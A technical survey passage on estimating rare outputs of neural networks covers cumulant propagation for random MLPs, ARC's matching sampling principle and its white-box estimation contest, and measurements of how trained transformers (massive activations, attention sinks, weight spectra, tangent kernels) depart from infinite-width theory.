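The standard deviation is now √2. The probability of exceeding four standard deviations is 0.0035, 55 times the Gaussian value, and the probability of exceeding six is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about 100,000 times the Gaussian value. Both versions of the layer become Gaussian as the number of heads goes to infinity, but their tails are very different with only one head.

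### Heavier tails in deep MLPs

The exponential tail follows from a general rule about products of independent variables. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, consider symmetric variables whose tails fall roughly like exp(−x^β), where β = 2 for a Gaussian. When such variables are independent, the value of 1/β for their product is the sum of their individual values. A product of two Gaussians therefore has 1/β = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which gives the exponential tail of attention with raw scores.

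The same rule applies to an MLP, where the signal passes through one Gaussian matrix after another. Vladimirova and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network of any finite width, the pre-activations in layer ℓ have β = 2/ℓ, by bounding the tail from both sides. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) had established the upper bound, which alone cannot show that tails become heavier with depth.

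A product of ℓ Gaussians has a heavier tail than a single Gaussian. For the product to reach x, each factor needs to reach only x^(1/ℓ), and the probability that they all do is roughly exp(−ℓx^(2/ℓ)/2). With three factors and x = 1,000, each needs to reach only 10, which has a joint probability of about exp(−150). A single Gaussian reaches 1,000 with a probability of about exp(−500,000).

Simulations agree with the theory. Vladimirova and colleagues sampled a million random networks with four hidden layers of four units each, and the tails in successive layers visually matched the predicted values of β. In a 100-layer network, *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) found that the tails kept growing heavier with depth.

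These theorems describe the far tail, which in a wide network begins beyond any output of practical interest. In the ReLU network with one hidden layer, the exponential decay dominates only at thresholds of order √n standard deviations, or about 30 for n = 1,000. At smaller thresholds, the ratio of depth to width matters more. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, derived the exact output density at finite width and showed that it becomes more heavy-tailed with depth and more Gaussian with width. As depth increases, its moments approach those of a Gaussian with log-normally distributed variance.

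This mixture allows the tails of deep MLPs and attention to be compared directly. In a random ReLU network with L layers of width n and σ² = 2, the logarithm of the output variance has variance of about 5L/n. At n = 1,000, the probability of exceeding four standard deviations is then about 2.8 times the Gaussian value for 10 layers and 35 times for 100 layers. A 10-layer MLP of this width departs from the Gaussian slightly more than the two-token softmax head, whose ratio is 2.4. The MLP's ratio approaches one as its width grows, while the head's stays at 2.4.

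## Rare outputs of a given random network

A tail probability over random weights is the probability that a fixed input produces a rare output when the weights are drawn at random. For a given network, the weights are already fixed, so the relevant probability is how often random inputs produce a rare output. These two probabilities can differ by orders of magnitude.

In a wide random ReLU network with σ² = 2, the value of a fourth-layer unit before the nonlinearity has variance 2 over random weights on any given input of typical length, so it exceeds 3 with probability 1.7%. But the kernel recursion gives a covariance of 1.21 between the unit's values on two unrelated inputs. So 1.21 of the variance comes from the unit's mean over inputs, which the weights fix, and only 0.79 comes from variation between inputs. If the mean is zero, a random input pushes the unit above 3 with a probability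 of about 4 in 10,000. If the mean is one standard deviation (1.1) below zero, the probability is about 2 in a million.

The MLP algorithms of Wu and colleagues estimate averages of this second kind, for standard Gaussian inputs. They also cover tail probabilities, because if the network ends in a step function that equals one above a threshold and zero below it, the average output is the probability of exceeding the threshold. The standard method, Monte Carlo sampling, runs N random inputs through the network and averages the outputs. Its expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, and it usually misses events much rarer than 1/N.

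### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues instead compute how the distribution of the inputs changes from layer to layer. They describe each layer's distribution by its cumulants up to some order K. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are covariances, and third-order cumulants measure skewness, including joint skewness between units. The Gaussian input has mean zero and identity covariance, and all its higher-order cumulants are zero.

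A matrix multiplication transforms cumulants exactly. If Z = WX, then

κ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zₖ) = Σ W_ia W_jb W_kc κ(X_a, X_b, X_c),

where the sum runs over a, b and c. Other orders follow the same rule, with one factor of W for each index. At order two this gives the familiar WΣWᵀ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of X.

The activation function φ is harder, because each cumulant of φ(Z) depends on infinitely many cumulants of Z. The algorithm therefore expands φ in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal to one another under a Gaussian distribution. Let Y be a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as Zᵢ. The k-th coefficient cₖ(i) is the average of the k-th derivative of φ at Y. If Zᵢ and Zⱼ are jointly Gaussian, then

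Cov(φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)) = Σₖ cₖ(i) cₖ(j) Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)ᵏ / k!,

with k running from 1 to infinity. A more general formula adds terms for the higher cumulants of Z.

The algorithm has to cut this sum off. Two different units in a wide random network typically have a covariance of order 1/√n, where n is the width, so each term is smaller than the one before it by a factor of √n. At K = 2, the first term is enough for pairs of different units.

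The same shortcut fails when i = j. The covariance is then the variance of a single unit, which stays of order one at any width, so the dropped terms never become small. The algorithm instead computes the variance from the average of φ(Y)², a one-dimensional integral with an exact solution for ReLU. At higher orders, it likewise expands powers of φ whenever an index repeats.

For odd K, the algorithm also tracks one number from order K + 1, in which all indices occur in pairs. At K = 1, this number is the sum of the variances. When Wu and colleagues removed both corrections, the error no longer fell as width increased, and the method performed worse than sampling.

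### The order-two step on a small layer

Take two independent standard Gaussian inputs x₁ and x₂ and a layer with two ReLU units,

Z₁ = x₁ and Z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Both units have mean zero and variance one before the ReLU, and their covariance is 0.6. After the ReLU, each has mean 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and mean square 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The derivative of ReLU is one for half of all inputs, so c₁ = 0.5 and the first term of the sum gives a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15.

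A second layer has one unit, U = φ(Z₁) − φ(Z₂), followed by another ReLU. The algorithm treats U as a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382.

| Quantity | Order-two estimate | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each first-layer output | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Variance of each first-layer output | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Covariance of the two outputs | 0.150 | 0.180 |
| Variance of U | 0.382 | 0.322 |
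| Mean of ReLU(U) | 0.246 | 0.178 |

The final estimate is 0.068 too high. The truncated covariance accounts for 0.020 of this error. The other 0.048 comes from treating U as Gaussian, although U is exactly zero for the 35% of inputs on which both units are off.

Both errors shrink in a wide layer. At width 256, two units typically have a correlation of about 1/16, which makes the second term of the sum only 2% as large as the first. U would also be closer to a Gaussian, because it would be a sum of 256 contributions instead of two. But using only the first term for the variances would give 0.25 instead of 0.341 at any width.

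### Error and running time

For random MLPs of fixed depth, Wu and colleagues found that using cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ. Sampling needs about nᴷ inputs to match this, with about n² operations per input. For K ≥ 3, a second version of the algorithm saves a factor of n by storing the cumulants as sums of products of smaller arrays.

| K | Squared error | Basic algorithm | Factorised algorithm | Sampling with the same error |
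|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

The formal guarantees are weaker than this table suggests because K must be a whole number. If the required squared error ε² is slightly below 1/n², the basic algorithm needs K = 3 and n⁴ operations, the same as sampling. Its guaranteed time is therefore of order n²/ε², no better than sampling. The factorised algorithm takes n³ operations at K = 3, and its guaranteed time is of order n/ε², a factor of n better than sampling. This guarantee requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n², since factorisation doesn't help at K = 1 or 2.

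Both theorems assume polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. However, Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to any activation that grows no faster than a polynomial. The error bound holds on average over random networks, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for every set of weights.

The theorems also assume a fixed number of layers L. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and in their experiments the error of deep networks grew roughly like Lᴷ. The relative error of sampling is 1/N at any depth. If depth grows in proportion to width, L/n stays constant, and so does the conjectured bound for each K. It is an open problem whether any method of this kind can match sampling in that regime.

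### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. For reference values, they ran about 17 billion random inputs through each network. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4, so adding more cumulants no longer helped. Results were similar for tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

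These comparisons use operation counts, not running times. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU of a network with four hidden layers by a step function at 3, which gives the same event as in the example at the start of this section. They compared the factorised algorithm at K = 3 with sampling on a similar budget, which allowed 5,695 random inputs. With that many inputs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, around 2 in a million. It beat all the other methods tested, including guessing zero, for probabilities down to almost 2 in 100 million.

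Skewness helps explain the result. For an output with a small skewness κ₃, measured in units of its standard deviation, the third cumulant changes the probability of exceeding t standard deviations by approximately

(κ₃/6)(t² − 1) p(t),

where p is the standard Gaussian density. With κ₃ = 0.1, the probability at t = 3 rises from 0.00135 to 0.0019, or by 44%. At t = 5 the same formula triples the probability. A correction that large means the neglected terms matter too, so a method with a fixed K must eventually fail far enough into the tail.

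Averaging over weights cannot give this correction. Flipping the signs of the last layer's weights flips the sign of the output, so the output's distribution over random weights is symmetric about zero and its third cumulant is zero. For a fixed network with random inputs, the third cumulant is generally not zero.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and colleagues work, treats the MLP result as a first case of a much broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* states it for any kind of network. An estimator receives the weights and a short explanation of the network's structure, no longer than a constant times the weights themselves. For every network there should be an explanation with which the estimator satisfies three conditions at every tolerance ε:

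- It takes no longer than running the network on 1/ε² inputs, up to a constant factor.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, as with 1/ε² random samples.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, the context, and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. The same explanation then has to work for many contexts.

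The third condition has no formal definition. ARC illustrates it with an estimator that examines 100 of the 2ᵐ possible m-bit inputs and finds an output of 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator whose explanation suggests an average of zero would estimate 100/2ᵐ, because nothing in the explanation implies that the unexamined inputs behave like the examined ones.

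Suppose a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes a few million samples and gives a product of 10⁻¹⁸, whereas observing the event directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. This only works if the conditions are independent, which the explanation has to establish from the network's structure because samples of the final output can't establish it.

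ARC had hoped to replace the word "mechanistic" with a formal criterion. It thought a mechanistic estimator might always beat sampling slightly, by a logarithmic factor, so researchers could search for estimators that do this. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December that this stronger conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. It refutes the version of the conjecture that counts queries to a random function. The version about running time is very likely false too, though disproving it may require an assumption from complexity theory.

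The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a method do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues consider it slight evidence against the principle. Beating sampling in this way would have been an imperfect proxy for being mechanistic anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run the network on carefully spread-out inputs, often do the same without being mechanistic.

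### A public test of depth

Depth is the main weakness of cumulant propagation on random MLPs, and in 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) organised a contest to improve on the method. Participants wrote programs that receive the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the mean of every unit in the last layer. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers allowed any method but strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling. According to AIcrowd, the platform that ran the contest, the score (lower is better) is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the compute budget used, with a minimum for methods that use very little compute.

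| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width n | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers L | 32 | 16 |
| L/n | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| Budget, in runs of the network | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Score of plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Score of a leading structured-sampling entry | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | – |
| Score of a strong cumulant entry | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The expectation turned out to be wrong in Phase 1. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reviewed the participants' write-ups and found that methods based on running the network were clearly ahead. Several of the best used a Kerdock rule, which is a fixed set of about 66,000 inputs. These inputs lie along the axes of many coordinate systems, arranged so that each axis makes the same angle with every axis of the other systems. One early entry of this kind, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation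 Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

Infinite-width theory explains why these points work so well. The NNGP kernel specifies how strongly a typical random network's outputs at two inputs are correlated, and hence how much the second input adds to the information from the first. Another participant used the kernel of a 32-layer ReLU network to prove that no fixed set of the same number of points, with nonnegative weights, can have an average squared error over random networks more than about 0.02% below that of the Kerdock rule. Averaging over random networks therefore helps in choosing which inputs to run on a given network.

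The best sampling-free method in the census extended cumulant propagation with a compressed fourth-order term. Its squared error was about eight times that of a Kerdock rule on the same networks, compared with about 35 times for the factorised K = 3 algorithm. The measured errors grew with depth L as L^2.69 at K = 3 and L^4.13 at K = 4, close to the conjectured exponents of 3 and 4. The failure at depth 32 therefore supports the error analysis of Wu and colleagues, although ARC had expected a different contest result.

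AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced a wider and shallower network to make cumulant methods more competitive. The change reduces L/n by a factor of eight, which by the conjecture should reduce the error at K = 3 by a factor of about 500. After the change, cumulant methods overtook sampling. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, a one-person team then in about tenth place, reported that a K = 3 method scored about 200 times better than pure sampling.

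The published K = 3 algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget, so most of the work went into compressing it. Each ReLU layer adds new skewness, which all later layers transform, and the algorithm must track each contribution separately. 504aldo found that dropping the older contributions made the error many times larger, but that a shared low-dimensional description could represent them with little loss of accuracy. Before that compression, adding an approximate fourth cumulant, computed from the covariance with one fitted number per layer, had halved the error. Fitted numbers like these partly tune the final program to random networks of this particular shape.

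Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. A participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November, but as of 5 December neither organiser appears to have published final results for either phase. The scores above are provisional because the final ranking depends on a new run with unseen networks. They do support the limited conclusion that, on random MLPs, cumulant methods beat sampling by a wide margin when L/n is small and lose to it when L/n is large.

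### What an extension to attention needs

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) lists extending the MLP work to transformers as a task that outside academics could take up. No one seems to have published such an extension, even for a random transformer with a single attention layer. Several features of attention make it difficult.

In a random MLP, raising K reduces the error because the neglected cumulants shrink with width, but in attention some of them don't shrink. When the weights are fixed and the tokens are random Gaussian vectors, the attention scores vary across inputs about as much as they vary across random weights. The coordinates of a head's output therefore remain dependent at any width, as they do when the weights are random.

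The next layer adds up all these small dependences. In the earlier example with two tokens and one head, the input to a ReLU unit after the head is a scale mixture with an excess kurtosis of about 0.12. An order-two method would treat this input as Gaussian and overestimate the unit's mean by about half a percent, however wide the layer is. Sampling about 100,000 inputs gives the same accuracy, and that number doesn't grow with width either. Higher orders would reduce the error, but each order would not shrink it by an extra factor of 1/n, as it does in an MLP.

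The dependence falls as 1/H, where H is the number of heads. Developers often widen transformers by adding heads of a fixed size, so H grows in proportion to n and the dependence shrinks like 1/n, as in an MLP. A theorem for this case may be easier to prove than one for a fixed number of heads.

With few heads, the natural approach is to condition on the scores. For a given score matrix, the layer is linear in the value vectors, so cumulant propagation can handle it. The algorithm must then average the results over all possible score matrices. With two tokens, the average for one row of attention weights is a one-dimensional integral. With four tokens, a head has 16 scores, so a grid with ten values per score has 10¹⁶ points. In a deep transformer, the scores in each layer also depend on those in the layers below.

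Drawing score matrices at random would avoid the grid, but it conflicts with the third condition of the matching sampling principle. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explicitly rules out trusting correlations found in 100 random draws, even when the draws come from a mechanistically computed description of a layer. Such a hybrid might still beat plain sampling in practice, but it would lack the protection ARC wants against a trained model whose rare behaviour differs from its typical behaviour.

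The Hermite expansion above applies to functions of one variable, but each softmax weight depends on a whole row of scores. An expansion in all the scores of a 2,048-token row has about 1.4 billion third-order coefficients. If the tokens are independent and identically distributed, symmetry makes most of these coefficients equal, but tokens at different positions in real text lack that symmetry.

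One could instead treat the exponentials and their sum separately. For 2,048 independent scores with variance one, the sum fluctuates by only about 3% of its mean, so an expansion around the mean looks feasible, and long contexts would make it easier. But the exponential grows faster than any polynomial, so it falls outside even the extension that Wu and colleagues expect for their theorems.

Language models also take discrete tokens as input, not Gaussian vectors. The means and covariances of the token vectors are easy to compute from token frequencies, but they don't capture events such as the same word occurring twice. Independent Gaussian vectors never coincide, but words in a text often repeat, and induction heads respond to these repetitions. In a large vocabulary, the repetition of one particular rare word barely affects the low-order cumulants, even if it completely changes the output.

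Discreteness can also help, because an algorithm can go through the possible tokens one by one. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) does this for a small trained transformer with one attention head and no MLP layers, which reads ten different numbers between 1 and 64 and outputs the largest. The estimator goes through each possible answer and each possible last number. Each attention score from the last position then depends only on one other number and its position, so the estimator can compute the score's distribution exactly from the weights, apart from rounding into ten bins. It assumes that the terms in the softmax denominator are independent.

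The trained model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.99990, and the estimate was 0.99992. The estimated error rate was therefore 8 in 100,000, while the actual rate was 10 in 100,000. For 100 copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, the estimate was on average 2.5 percentage points too high. Wu gives no error bound and doesn't compare the estimator with sampling that uses the same amount of compute. The method also needs tables with an entry for every pair of tokens. These are easy to handle for 64 numbers, but a vocabulary of 50,000 would require 2.5 billion entries per head. Such tables would not be enough for a second attention layer, because each token's vector would already depend on all the tokens before it.

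## How trained transformers depart from the limits

Infinite-width theory mostly describes networks with random weights, but every model in practical use is trained. Measurements on trained transformers can separately test the theory's main assumptions: that the weights are independent random numbers, that the activations are close to Gaussian, that the tangent kernel stays constant, and that behaviour changes smoothly with width.

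### The spectra of trained weights

A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretch factors. For a large matrix of independent random entries, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the distribution of the singular values. If the matrix is n × n and its entries have variance 1/n, all singular values lie between 0 and 2 in the limit of large n. A singular value well above 2 indicates structure, because it takes a pattern across many entries to stretch one direction that much.

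Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared this law with the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. Query matrices had clear outliers in all three models, while the output matrices W_O stayed much closer to the random prediction. In the layers of Pythia and Llama that they examined in detail, the key and value matrices also had outliers.

They also checked whether the outliers reflect the data by comparing the directions a matrix stretches most with the directions in which its inputs vary most. In one MLP matrix of BERT, the overlap for outlying singular values was above 0.5, while a random direction in the same 768-dimensional space would have a best match of about 0.1. In Pythia, such overlaps appeared within the first 1,000 training steps. These overlaps kept growing for the query, key and value matrices but later shrank for W_O.

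Rotating a matrix's singular vectors leaves its spectrum unchanged, so a spectrum inside the Marchenko–Pastur range doesn't prove that the matrix is random. W_O could have such a spectrum and still have singular vectors closely aligned with the other trained matrices.

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, zeroed roughly the largest third of the singular values in Mistral-7B's attention matrices. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 81% to 26%, close to chance. They interpret the removed values as learned outliers, but their threshold looks too low for that, because with the standard formula for the edge of the noise spectrum, it would also flag about 31% of the singular values of a square matrix of pure noise.

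The smaller singular values are not just noise either. When Dewage and colleagues zeroed about a fifth of the singular values of LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices, all below their threshold, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66% to 25%, again chance level. Zeroing about a third of the singular values of W_O, also below the threshold, lowered accuracy by only five percentage points. Trained attention weights are therefore not just a few learned directions added to random noise, though W_O comes closest to that description.

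### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that many language models have activations far larger, relative to the median, than a Gaussian distribution would produce. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, with about 40,000 activations, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Among 40,000 draws from a Gaussian, the largest magnitude is typically about six times the median.

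In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in only two coordinates of the token vector, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They work like constants that the model has stored in unimportant tokens, and their values hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. Setting four of them to zero reduced average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their means left accuracy almost unchanged.

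No single Gaussian fits these activations. A standard deviation of 0.3 would match the median but put the largest value almost 9,000 standard deviations from zero. Matching the total variance requires a standard deviation of about 16, because the four massive activations account for about 99% of the sum of squares. Almost all the other activations are far too small for a Gaussian that wide. The kurtosis of this layer's activations is about 20,000, compared with 3 for a Gaussian and 3.12 for the output of a random attention head with two tokens.

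Giving each coordinate at each position its own mean handles the first token, whose massive activations are nearly constant, but not the first full stop, which comes at a different position in each text. Suppose the full stop falls at a given position in 2% of texts. The affected coordinate at that position is then near zero in 98% of texts and huge in the rest, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 45 however large the spike is. A method that tracks only means and covariances would not capture this kurtosis.

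Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the spikes arise. The MLP blocks of Llama models multiply two linear functions of their input. For a token with massive activations, each output coordinate is therefore approximately a quadratic function hᵀSh of the block's input h. In most coordinates, no eigenvalue of the matrix S stands out. In the few coordinates that spike, S has one dominant eigenvalue λ with eigenvector e, so the output is about

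λ (e · h)².

These coordinates share almost the same e, so they spike together when a token vector points in that direction. The first token's vector points that way because the token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text, and that map turns it towards e. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of vocabulary tokens produced spikes when placed first. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the spikes by adding values of the opposite sign. With random weights, S would be a sum of thousands of unrelated products, and none of its eigenvalues would dominate.

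### Attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations usually also attract a large share of attention, regardless of their meaning, and researchers call them attention sinks. In a text of 4,096 tokens, uniform or random attention would give the first token about 0.2% of the total on average. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token's share was 46.7% in a model with 15 billion parameters, and 83% in one of its layers. If the other scores have variance one, a token must score about 8.7 above average to receive 46.7% of the attention from the last of 4,096 tokens, and random scores practically never get that high.

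Normalisation links spikes to sinks. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every token vector to a fixed length. A vector dominated by a few huge coordinates then becomes nearly the same sparse vector in every text, so its key is nearly constant. Heads can learn queries that give this key a high score. This is useful because softmax weights must add up to one, so even a head whose output isn't needed has to attend to some token. By attending to the first token, it adds roughly the same vector at every position.

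Sinks also provide indirect evidence about how queries align with keys, which seems not to have been measured directly. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that once massive activations appear in LLaMA2-7B, scores averaged over heads are mostly negative between ordinary tokens and slightly positive towards the sinks. These averages would be close to zero if the query and key matrices were independent. Fu and colleagues observed that weight matrices in BERT often resemble the identity, which also suggests that training correlates queries with keys.

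Attention scores become less Gaussian during training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that their kurtosis rises during pretraining, while attention becomes more concentrated, as measured by its falling entropy.

### Removing spikes and sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 billion tokens each to see which design choices cause the two phenomena.

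| Variant | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Key dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

Changing the normalisation removed most of the spikes but not the sinks, while gating each head's output removed both. The gate multiplies each coordinate of the output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. It can therefore shut off a head's output without a sink. In Qiu and colleagues' model, such a gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and reduced perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76.

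Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, use random-matrix theory to describe how gating affects attention sinks. A sink adds one strong direction to the covariance between tokens, with an eigenvalue outside the Marchenko–Pastur range, and the gate weakens that direction. They note that Qwen3-Next, a large production model, has adopted gating. However, the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that adding gates to an existing model would require retraining it.

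A trained model's sinks can depend on its spikes. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that deleting the MLP output that creates the spikes also eliminates the sinks. This is compatible with the table, because a model that never had spikes can learn another way to mark the first token.

Models differ in how much they depend on massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found that zeroing these activations raised perplexity on WikiText from 5 to 26,000,000 for Mistral-7B, but only from 4.9 to 5.3 for Falcon-2-11B. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations.

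Near-Gaussian activations can survive long training. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser, a simpler normalisation and an extra projection of the embeddings. Its activations had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,819 in standard models. This is strong evidence that the training recipe causes the outliers, not the transformer itself. But coordinates that each look Gaussian can still depend on one another, as they do in a random attention head.

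Making the model wider does not remove sinks. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues increased the key dimension from 8 to 128, the share of heads with a sink rose from 4% to 46%. Increasing the number of heads from 8 to 32 raised that share from 37% to 46%. They suggest that a larger key dimension gives a head more room to separate the sink's key from the others.

### How far the tangent kernel moves

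The NTK changes during ordinary training. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) found that it changed rapidly at first and within three or four epochs outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of three. It then kept changing at a constant speed. A kernel taken between 15% and 45% of the way through training performed as well as the fully trained network.

Whether the kernel appears to settle later in training depends partly on how one plots it. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) plotted the kernel's performance on logarithmic scales and found that it improved steadily through most of training rather than leveling off early. The kernel can also change abruptly. In small experiments with large learning rates, *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that the kernel's alignment with the training targets usually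 jumps when the curvature of the loss falls.

There is much less evidence for transformers. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer on ten inputs for 800 epochs. The kernel changed a great deal in the first 50 epochs and was then close to its final form. Its heat maps looked identical after epoch 219, though ten inputs and a linear scale could hide slow improvement. If the kernel does settle early, that could justify a linear approximation from that point onwards, much as in fine-tuning. The whole run would still not be in the kernel regime, because the final kernel depends on the data. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel remains stable when fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and the network is wide enough. There seems to be no published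 measurement of the kernel during language model pretraining.

Induction heads provide indirect evidence that features change during pretraining. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that these heads form abruptly early in training and leave a visible bump in the loss curve. A fixed kernel with small steps and a constant learning rate can't produce such a bump, because the model would be linear in its parameters and the loss convex, so the loss could only fall more and more slowly. With squared error, for instance, the loss is a sum of terms cₖ² exp(−2λₖt), where the λₖ are the kernel's eigenvalues, and each term falls fastest at the start. A plateau followed by a sudden drop therefore requires the features to change. The feature-learning limits have nonlinear equations, which allow such a drop.

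### Agreement between networks of different widths

The best evidence for the feature-learning limits comes from training the same architecture at several widths under μP. If a limit describes real networks, all networks that are wide enough should behave alike. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this with image classifiers and with transformers trained on text. They fixed the number of heads, so the key dimension grew with the width.

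The loss curves of wide networks were nearly identical, at least early in training. How wide a network had to be depended on the task:

| Task | Width needed | Training length |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M | 128 | one pass |
| ImageNet | about 512 | four passes |
| Wikitext-103 | about 4,000 | one pass |

The agreement went beyond average loss. Wide networks also gave the correct answer similar scores on individual test examples, and the transformers had similar attention matrices. After training, the distribution of a transformer's pre-activations was still fairly close to a Gaussian, though with a different mean and variance. In the image classifiers, the distribution was clearly non-Gaussian but almost the same at every width. A limit can therefore describe a trained network well even when the Gaussian approximation fails.

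The agreement weakens as training continues. On ImageNet and text, narrow networks fell behind first and wider ones later, so the width needed to match the limit grows with training time. One pass through Wikitext-103 covers only about 100 million words, while current language models train on trillions of tokens. The experiments therefore don't establish that even GPT-3's width of 12,288 is enough for a full training run. Vyas and colleagues say their conclusions apply to a fixed training time, not to width and training time growing together.

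The simplest correction to the theory, an expansion around the infinite-width limit, predicts that the gap in loss shrinks as 1/n, where n is the width. Vyas and colleagues instead found that, late in training, the gap followed power laws whose exponents depended on the task and differed clearly from 1.

Random initialisation is not the main cause of the differences between narrow and wide networks. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes the variation between seeds, but the average still did worse than a single wide network. In a simple model, this was because narrow networks have kernels that match the task less well, so they learn more of it slowly. The differences were larger with repeated passes over a small dataset. Training loss then failed to converge even at large width, and with noisy labels some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

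*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* later gave an account of learning-rate transfer that fits this picture, since it also separates what depends on width from what barely does. Neither study tests rare outputs. Vyas and colleagues measured the average squared difference between predictions, which could be tiny even if two networks disagreed completely on one input in a million.

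### Which assumptions survive

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Fails at initialisation** | |
| The output variance of an attention layer converges to a constant | False for 1/√d scaling with a fixed number of heads |
| The number of tokens is small compared with the key dimension | False for long contexts |
| **Fails through training** | |
| Weights are independent | Queries, keys and values develop outliers that match the data |
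| Scores and activations are close to Gaussian | Sinks and massive activations in most standard models, but not under every recipe |
| The tangent kernel stays constant | It changes substantially in training from scratch, less in some fine-tuning |
| **Survives in part** | |
| Behaviour changes smoothly with width | True under μP for a fixed training time, with growing deviations later |

The smooth dependence on width supports the feature-learning limits, but it does little to help directly with rare outputs, because those limits give no simple formula for how a trained network's outputs are distributed over its inputs. Gaussian formulas would give one, but they depend on assumptions that training usually breaks.

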